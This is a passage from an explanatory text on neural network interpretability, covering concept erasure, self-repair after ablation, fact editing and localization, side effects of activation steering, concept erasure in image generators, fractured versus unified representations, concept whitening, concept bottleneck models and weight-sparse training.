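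Even a linear threshold can sometimes distinguish two groups with equal averages. Suppose one group has the value 1 in nine cases out of ten and −9 in the tenth, while the other has −1 in nine cases and 9 in the tenth. Both groups average zero, so a linear classifier trained with the usual error learns nothing, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90 per cent of cases correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that a linear score can still rank one group above the other when their averages are equal.

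Other methods use a different standard of erasure. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE, which trains a linear classifier to recover the concept and a projection of limited size to stop the classifier from recovering it.

### Removing parts of speech from language models

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and others introduced, erases a concept from a layer and measures how much worse the model performs. The original experiments used INLP. When Belrose and colleagues repeated them on BERT, INLP did the most harm at layer 6, but LEACE did the most at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible because INLP removed almost half of the layer's dimensions, but the disagreement shows that the layer where a concept appears to matter most can depend on the eraser.

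Erasing a concept from one layer also lets later layers rebuild it. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to each layer in turn and fits every eraser to the activations left by the earlier ones. These are some of the resulting prediction errors, in bits per byte of text:

| Change to the model | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 |
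| Random dimensions removed | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech removed with LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Parts of speech removed with SAL, an older method | 3.24 | 4.69 |
| For comparison: predicting from word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The models clearly depend on the directions that LEACE removed. But Pythia did worse than a method that ignores context, which is hard to explain by losing part-of-speech information alone. The erasure probably also disrupted later layers by giving them activations unlike any from training. The random control is weak because random dimensions may carry much less of the layer's variation than the ones LEACE removes.

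### When later layers compensate

Removing part of a network can also have too small an effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts about facts. They ablated the model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, one at a time by replacing each layer's output with the output it gave for a different prompt.

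A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the score of the predicted word while all other layers stay the same. The total effect of ablating a layer also includes how later layers respond. When middle layers were ablated, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Some later attention layers contributed more, and later feedforward networks, which often lower the predicted word's score, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, so dropout can't have caused these responses.

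A small ablation effect therefore doesn't show that a part is unimportant. If a layer adds 1 point to a score and later layers make up 70 per cent of the loss when it is removed, the score falls by only 0.3 points. Removing a layer that adds 0.5 points lowers the score more if later layers don't compensate, although that layer contributes half as much in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon when they ablated single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, on ordinary text. They measure it as

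self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair ranged from almost none for some words to enough to raise the score above its original value for others.

Some of this compensation needs no backup mechanism. Before computing its final scores, a language model divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the divisor is smaller and everything that remains is scaled up. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it shrinks the divisor by a factor of 1.02. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers,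 though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Another part of the compensation comes from units that partly cancel what earlier layers add. If a head adds 1 point and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no other part has taken over the head's work. The units involved differed between prompts. In one small model, no unit ranked among the top ten compensating for a particular head on more than 16 per cent of the words examined.

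Ablation is still useful despite these findings. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they are often easy to identify even when other parts partially compensate for their removal. Researchers can also hold later parts at their original values to measure the direct effect.

Layers also counteract one another without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. The cosine between consecutive layers' contributions was typically between −0.15 and −0.3. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others.

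Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. They haven't tested this directly. If they are right, a direction found in one layer may represent a feature that the next layer will remove. This could also explain why researchers sometimes have to strengthen a dictionary entry to ten times its normal maximum before the model's behaviour changes.

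### Where a fact is and where to change it

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a network stores something. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, could output correctly.

Causal tracing locates a fact by adding noise to the word vectors for the subject, then restoring the original activations in a few layers and measuring how much of the right answer's probability returns. For a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A method called ROME then changed one weight matrix so that the model gave a chosen false answer.

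The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there (correlation −0.13).

This may be partly because there was little variation left to explain, since ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the maximum possible change at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing and strengthening facts, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information from others.

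Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then made the model's answers more truthful by adding a vector to those heads' outputs. The same simple edit worked much less well at random heads, which seemed to confirm that the probes had located truthfulness.

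Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the attention output weights in every layer, but so did editing 16 random heads. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five worked equally well, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. A trained edit can add information that a location did not contain, much as a flexible alignment map can create the causal link it is meant to detect.

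### The side effects of steering

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to a model's activations while it generates text. If behaviours were separate, steering one would leave most others unchanged. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested this with 67 behaviours in three language models. They steered each behaviour they could reliably control, and another model scored the resulting text for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

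Steering one behaviour changed another in 33 to 50 per cent of the tested pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. These are total effects over the widest range of strengths that still produced usable text, so gentler steering should have smaller effects. Some directions were much more selective than others. In Gemma 3 4B, steering "initiative" affected 36 other behaviours, compared with nine for "harmful-intent detection".

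Some links between behaviours are unsurprising, because a more thorough answer is usually less concise. One contrast, between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64 per cent of the variance in the effects of steering. In ordinary text from the same models, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6 to 10.0 per cent of the variance. Steering therefore links behaviours more closely than normal use does.

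The angle between two steering directions was a poor predictor of their side effects, explaining at most 23 per cent of the variance. One reason is that the side effects can be asymmetric, while the angle is the same whichever direction is used for steering. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

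A two-unit layer shows how such an asymmetry can arise. Suppose we steer behaviour 1 with (1, 0) and behaviour 2 with (0, 1), while later layers detect them with the weights (1, −1) and (1, 1). Steering either behaviour raises it by 1. But steering behaviour 1 also raises behaviour 2 by 1, and steering behaviour 2 lowers behaviour 1 by 1, even though the steering directions are perpendicular.

Ong and colleagues used this distinction to forecast the side effects of steering from unsteered text. They estimated how a steering direction would change by the time it reached a later layer, then applied a probe for each behaviour at that layer. Among the tenth of effects they predicted to be largest, they got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) instead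 tries to limit side effects by finding the least disruptive change that still moves the activations far enough along the chosen direction.

### Erasing the horse but keeping the donkey

Image generators allow a more visible test, because anyone can see which objects disappear. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, compared 13 methods for erasing a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some change the weights permanently and others intervene while the model generates a picture. The targets were dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. These are average results for four methods that change the weights, in per cent:

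| Method | Target absent when the prompt names it | Related concepts preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

CPE comes close to removing a concept cleanly if we consider only targets named in the prompt and unrelated concepts. Related concepts, such as donkeys when the target is a horse, are harder to preserve. None of the 13 methods erased more than 90 per cent of named targets while preserving more than 80 per cent of related concepts. Targets can also reappear when a prompt implies them without naming them, for example by mentioning a jockey at a racetrack. With SEOT, which preserved 85.1 per cent of related concepts, implied targets appeared in 24.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 58.7 per cent in the original model.

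Wang and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable when concepts share a region of activation space. Let κ be the fraction of the target's region that other concepts also occupy, ε the highest remaining chance that any prompt produces the target, and L a limit on how fast that chance can change as the activations move. Reducing the chance from 1 to ε requires moving the target's activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a fraction κ of that movement also affects other concepts, their activations move on average by at least

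κ(1 − ε)/L

The proof assumes that erasure must move every activation in the target's region, including the shared part. The estimate of κ is less strict than the theory, because it counts a target's activation as shared if a neighbour's activation is merely close to it. In the earlier example of two parallel rows of points, the estimate would be 1, even though a single threshold separates the rows perfectly.

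The measurements only partly fit the argument. STEREO preserved 1.8 per cent of related concepts when removing dogs, where the estimated overlap was 0.89, and 32.0 per cent when removing castles, where it was 0.27. More was lost where the overlap was higher, as predicted. But losing two-thirds of the concepts related to castles is far more damage than such a small overlap would suggest, so much of it must come from the method.

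Better methods can reduce such damage. *OrthoEraser* (2026) finds that units coupled to an unwanted concept also carry harmless content, and restricts its changes to directions perpendicular to that content. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that its method removed Snoopy slightly more thoroughly than an earlier one while changing pictures of Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and dogs less. For Mickey, a standard measure of change was 4.43 with the new method and 5.72 with the earlier one. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes a method that removed Van Gogh's style and left five other artists' styles largely intact.

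Erasing several concepts at once is harder. The method that removed Van Gogh's style had an average success rate of 96.2 per cent when it erased five concepts separately, but only 83.9 per cent when it erased them together. Most of the drop came from nudity and churches, for which the success rate fell to 65.0 and 67.0 per cent. Shared units could explain this, but so could the training procedure, which averaged the five goals and may have favoured the easier ones.

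## Can a network be trained so that its concepts stay separate?

Erasing one concept from a network often damages others, perhaps because of how the network was trained rather than what its task requires. Kumar and colleagues argue that ordinary training tangles concepts more than necessary. They imagine a generator in which hair colour and foliage change together. If they are right, a different kind of training might produce networks whose concepts researchers can identify and change one at a time.

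### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compare two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each hidden unit also has one output per pixel, so researchers can display all of a unit's outputs as a picture. They can't do this for a photograph classifier because it has far too many possible inputs.

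One network comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users picked the ones they liked from 15 at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm altered and combined the networks that had produced them. The networks began very small and gained units and connections over generations. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing its computation, replaced its weights with random numbers, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked the same as the original.

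The hidden units of the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. This network has only 24 distinct unit pictures, since its other units pass earlier results along. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output, after 12 layers.

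Changing a single weight also affects the two networks' pictures differently. In the evolved network, one weight controls the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distort the skull and usually break its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, while a weight in the trained network that changes the apple's size also changes its stem.

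The opposite of a fractured, entangled representation is a unified, factored one, in which the network encodes each regularity once and reuses it, and independent properties can change independently. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), as a simple case of symmetry. Three formulas for it illustrate the terms. Suppose gradient descent adjusts only the lettered weights, using only positive values of x, until the slope on the right is 0.5:

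| Formula | Starting weights | Slope on the right after training | Slope on the left after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| w(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) | w = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| u ReLU(x) + v ReLU(−x) | u = 1, v = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a ReLU(x) − bx | a = 2, b = 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

All three formulas equal |x| at the start. The formula with w is unified, so the left side changes in the same way as the right. The formula with u and v is fractured but not entangled, so the left side stays the same when the right side changes. In the formula with a and b, the two sides share b, so making the right side flatter makes the left side steeper.

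The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed goal tends to produce both faults, even in large models.

### Objections to the comparison

Kumar and colleagues selected the weight changes they display, but say they tried to show both networks at their best while keeping the examples representative, and they published the full set. To check whether the trained network is orderly along mixtures of units rather than single ones, they redrew its layers along the directions in which the activations vary most, which revealed only slightly more order. They also changed weights along random directions, which doesn't favour single units, and again only the evolved network changed in an orderly way. Networks with only ReLUs were disorderly too.

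The networks' different histories are a more serious problem. Picbreeder's users chose among altered copies of earlier networks, so networks whose altered copies produced sensible pictures were likely to have more descendants. This selection may partly explain why changing the evolved network's weights has orderly effects. The evolved network also had an advantage because its picture arose from its own structure, while the trained network had to copy that picture.

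Kumar and colleagues agree that history is part of the explanation. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of the skull's ancestry, well before anything like a face, and later networks inherited it. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced networks with more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

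The networks are also tiny, and each draws only one picture. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might benefit much more from encoding symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. But they argue that more data may only hide the fracture, since the trained network's skull also looks perfect despite the fracture inside the network, and that the problem would remain for topics with little data.

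This reply makes the hypothesis hard to test from a model's answers, because mistakes count as evidence for fracture but correct answers don't count against it. It has to be tested by looking inside large models, where the evidence is mixed. Researchers have found ordered circles and curves for weekdays and colours, which suggest regular structure, at least for common topics.

Another objection comes from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that independently trained models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. That would be surprising if each model entangled its concepts arbitrarily. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested the extent of this similarity in 16 language models. For each pair of models, they measured the distances between the activation vectors of the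 same sentences and correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 when they compared each sentence only with the nearest 0.5 per cent of the set.

The models are therefore much more similar in their broad layout than in fine distinctions. Part of the gap may be statistical, because correlations tend to fall when distances cover a narrower range. Wu and Khosla also cite a 2026 study that corrected for layer width and the choice of layers. It found that overall similarity then largely stopped rising with scale, while agreement about which items are neighbours still rose. In any case, similar distances between activation vectors don't show whether the weights behind them are unified, since the two skull networks produce the same output in very different ways.

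### What tangled weights do to later learning

Lehman and Stanley looked for a practical consequence of these differences. They repeatedly trained networks on part of a picture, such as the region around the skull's mouth, as the mouth opened in small steps and closed again. They then measured how much the rest of the original picture had deteriorated, a loss of earlier learning called catastrophic forgetting.

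After 30 cycles, the evolved networks had forgotten less than networks trained from scratch in all four tasks with a natural change, such as the mouth opening or the apple losing its stem. This was true even though the researchers had searched for the best size, activation function and training method for the trained networks. All the networks forgot a great deal when the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, so unified structure helps only with changes that fit it.

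Small size alone probably doesn't explain the evolved networks' advantage, because networks trained from scratch with the same compact structure forgot more than larger ones. But adding spare units to the evolved networks did make them forget more, even though the enlarged networks drew the same pictures at first. Lehman and Stanley think training turns the spare units into new, disorderly features.

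The best evidence comes from networks that all learned by gradient descent. For the butterfly, Lehman and Stanley penalized hidden units during initial training if they responded differently at mirrored positions on the left and right. This penalty reduced later forgetting by 47 per cent on average over 20 runs, while enforcing the wrong symmetry, between top and bottom, increased forgetting. None of these networks had evolved, so the benefit must come from the representation that the penalty produced. But Lehman and Stanley could write this penalty only because they already knew which regularity to look for.

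Forgetting is a better test of entanglement than of fracture. The fractured formula with u and v in the table shows no forgetting on the left side, even though it encodes the two halves separately.

### Rewarding regularity without naming it

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to encourage regular structure without specifying it in advance. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, alongside the main one. It squeezes the main network's activations into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct them, and the main network has to make this easy while it learns its task:

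total error = task error + λ × reconstruction error

UFO stands for "unified factored organizer". It changes what the network learns, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network after training.

In one version, the autoencoder compresses a single unit's outputs for all 65,536 pixels of a butterfly picture into two numbers. A symmetrical pattern is easier to reconstruct than an irregular one. In another, it compresses all of a layer's outputs for one pixel into four numbers. Sheppard and colleagues rescale the activations to a fixed mean and variance, so the main network can't reduce the reconstruction error just by making its activations smaller.

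The autoencoder could also learn to reconstruct irregular patterns, which would defeat the purpose. To discourage this, it is trained only on the activations it already reconstructs best. In the version that compresses single units, these are the best-reconstructed quarter of each unit's outputs. The main network still receives the reconstruction error for all activations, so it has to make the irregular ones more regular.

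In successful runs, many more units had symmetrical patterns than after ordinary training. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks shown drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The network trained to make each unit compressible also had many redundant units. A unified representation should encode each regularity only once, even though the redundant copies may themselves be regular.

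Sheppard and colleagues then tested a small transformer on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with 9,312 possible problems. It trained on half of them. Such models often fit their training problems quickly but solve new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. With only weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, the model took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99 per cent accuracy on new problems. Adding an autoencoder gave these medians:

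| What the autoencoder compresses | Trained on its best reconstructions | Trained on everything | Random and never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feedforward unit | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| Each attention connection | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| Each layer's feedforward units | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| Each layer's attention connections | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

The fastest version needed about a twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. But even a random autoencoder more than halved the number of steps when it compressed whole layers, so some of the gain must come from forcing activations to vary in only a few ways, whatever the autoencoder has learned. The experiment didn't measure whether the model keeps concepts separate, and faster generalisation doesn't show that it does.

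Training the method's autoencoder takes extra computation, which the step counts don't include. The versions that compress single units or connections also need a fixed place for every possible input, so they can't handle ordinary text. A preference for compressible activations is only one possible assumption about good structure. Locatello and colleagues proved that some such assumption is necessary, but not that this one leads to the concepts people use.

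### Giving each concept its own axis

Researchers who already know which concepts they want can assign each one to a unit. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) do this in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* by changing how a layer's activation vectors are arranged. Users supply example pictures for each concept, which can come from a different dataset than the training pictures.

The method has two steps. Whitening subtracts the average activation vector and rescales the layer so that every unit has a variance of 1 and no two units are correlated. If μ is the average and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances, it replaces each vector z with

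W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Many matrices W satisfy this condition, because rotating whitened data leaves it white. The second step chooses the rotation that gives the examples of each concept the highest average value on that concept's axis.

The two-unit layer with the tiger, zebra, lion and horse is a convenient example. Its average is (1.5, 1.5), and its units are negatively correlated. With the tiger and zebra as examples of "striped" and the tiger and lion as examples of "cat", the method gives:

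| Photograph | A | B | Stripe axis, A + B − 3 | Cat axis, (A − B)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zebra | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Lion | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Horse | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Each new unit represents one concept. In a real network, this step replaces batch normalisation, which rescales units but doesn't remove correlations between them. Chen and colleagues report that large image classifiers modified this way were about as accurate as the originals after at most one more pass through the training data. This suggests that a network can be accurate without spreading concepts across units, at least for the chosen concepts in one layer.

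The method works perfectly in the example because stripes and cats are uncorrelated among the four animals. If their correlation were 0.6, two uncorrelated axes couldn't both match their concepts exactly. If the mismatch were split equally, each axis could have a correlation of at most 0.95 with its concept. As with linear erasure, information about a concept can also remain on other axes in non-linear form.

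A named axis may also track something simpler than its name suggests. Chen and colleagues found that, in an early layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis to warm colours. They consider this useful because it shows how the network builds up a concept from layer to layer. But it also means that labelling an axis "airplane" doesn't make it represent airplanes if the layer can't yet compute that concept.

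### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model forces the network to base its decision on named concepts, which concept whitening does not. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide a classifier into two parts. The first predicts a list of concepts from the image, and the second predicts the class from those concepts alone. If the model mistakes a flaw in an X-ray for a bone spur, a doctor can correct that concept, which updates the model's prediction.

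Koh and colleagues train these models in three ways. In an independent bottleneck, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In a sequential bottleneck, it learns from the first part's predictions after the first part has finished training. In a joint bottleneck, both parts learn together by minimising

class error + λ × (sum of concept errors)

They tested the models on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a grade for the severity of arthritis, and on 11,788 bird photographs, with 112 attributes and 200 species. For the X-rays, the table gives the root mean square error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake. For the birds, it gives the percentage of wrong answers:

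| Model | Arthritis grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard, with linear probes for the concepts | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the X-rays, all three versions of the bottleneck network were at least as accurate as the standard network. For the birds, the bottleneck added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points to the error. This loss seems to come from having to pass everything through 112 attributes, rather than from learning the attributes. When Koh and colleagues trained a network to predict both species and attributes, without making the species depend on the attributes, the species error fell to 16.2 per cent.

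Correcting wrong concepts considerably improved the models' accuracy. But a correction changes only what the second part receives, so, as Koh and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the concept causes the class in reality. Swelling might help predict arthritis without causing it.

### When a concept score carries more than its concept

A score for "red wings" can contain information unrelated to wing colour, a problem known as leakage. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the model gives one a score of 0.83 and the other a score of 0.91. With a threshold of 0.5, both predictions are correct. But if the difference is consistent, the second part of the model can separate the species with a threshold of 0.87. The model then appears to tell the species apart by wing colour, even though both have red wings.

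Leakage also makes corrections misleading. If a user raises a bird's red-wing score from 0.83 to 1 to confirm that its wings are red, the model will switch to the other species. The change adds no new information about the wings, but it overwrites the hidden signal.

The results for birds are consistent with leakage. The joint model's species error rate was 4.4 percentage points lower than the sequential model's, but it got only slightly fewer attributes wrong per bird, an average of about 3.5 compared with 3.8. Koh and colleagues note that joint training lets the model adjust its version of the concepts to improve its class predictions. The model had considerable room to do this in the bird experiment, because each attribute's error counted only a hundredth as much as the species error.

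This isn't proof, because even a few better attributes might help with difficult species. The sequential model also passed on continuous scores and did no better than the independent one. If the joint model's advantage is due to leakage, it probably depends on training the scores to predict the species, not just on allowing values between 0 and 1. On the X-rays, joint training had no advantage over sequential training.

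Individual annotations of the bird images were noisy, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings". The label is therefore closer to "belongs to a species that usually has black wings", and a network could predict it by recognising the species from its beak. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same species-level labels and contrasts them with the X-ray labels, which can differ between patients with the same grade. It also acknowledges that results depend heavily on λ, because a larger value enforces the experts' concepts more strongly.

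There are several ways to reduce leakage:

- Train the second part on true concept labels, as in the independent bottleneck. It then can't learn to use hidden signals, because the labels contain none.
- Round every score to 0 or 1. The two red-winged species would then have the same score. The model could still send a signal by getting some attributes wrong on purpose, and eight yes-or-no attributes are enough to distinguish 256 species, but these mistakes would show up in the concept error.
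- Add the missing concepts. If two species match on every listed attribute, the model can separate them only by leakage.
- Provide a separate path for information that isn't on the list. This reduces the pressure to hide it in the concept scores. But as Koh and colleagues point out, users then can't change one concept in isolation, because the same information may also reach the output by the other path.

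Researchers could also test the explanation for the bird results by rounding the joint model's scores and retraining its second part. If leakage explains the joint model's advantage over the sequential model, most of that advantage should disappear.

### From one layer to the whole network

Concept whitening and concept bottlenecks constrain a chosen layer but leave the computation before it largely unconstrained. The earlier layers that detect whether a bird has black wings, for example, may be as entangled as those of any other classifier. Chen and colleagues accept this as a compromise, since explaining every computation would require more constraints and make the network less flexible.

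Extending these methods to every layer would require a list of suitable concepts for each one, with examples, and Rudin and colleagues pointed out that such lists are hard to make. Using the same list for every layer wouldn't work either, as the early "airplane" axis shows. Even if every unit had a name, we wouldn't know how one layer's concepts produce the next layer's. With two fully connected layers of 512 units, each concept would be a weighted sum of 512 others, for a total of 262,144 weights. If each unit had only four non-zero incoming weights, there would be 2,048 connections, and a person could read each unit as a short rule.

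Weight-sparse training aims for a network in which most weights are zero. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it changes the network's own connections. Barez and colleagues list it among the methods that make a network interpretable by design, along with training for sparse features and sparse attention.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether removing connections produces more orderly networks for drawing the Picbreeder images. The method compares the output patterns of all the units in a layer. If two are nearly the same, it deletes one with all its connections, retrains the rest and repeats. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units had clearer and more symmetrical patterns.

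Do and colleagues then changed each remaining weight slightly and used a model that can interpret images to check whether the result still showed, for example, a skull. A network's score is the share of its weights that pass. With the same number of weights, three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, butterfly and apple, while their own method scored above 0 on all three. The score therefore depends on which connections remain, not just how many. However, a weight that does almost nothing also passes, so the score measures how often the picture stays recognizable after a change, not how meaningful the change is.

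Do and colleagues also varied the number of layers by up to three in either direction. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and dropped quickly on both sides. More complex pictures tended to need more layers, but an estimate based on complexity could be off by as many as six layers. Finding an orderly network may therefore require training and pruning many candidates.

Sparse networks can also be difficult to train directly. Kumar and colleagues took the evolved skull network's original sparse wiring, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent. All three attempts got stuck and failed to reproduce the skull, while the version with ordinary, denser layers learned it easily. Do and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a dense network and removing connections later, but this requires computation to train the dense network and for every round of retraining.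 They tested only simple fully connected networks, because nobody knows what an ideally organised convolutional network or transformer would look like.

Even a very sparse network can mix concepts, though its sparse weights make the mixture easy to see. For example, a unit with only two incoming connections, one from a dog detector and one from an aeroplane detector, responds to both dogs and aeroplanes.
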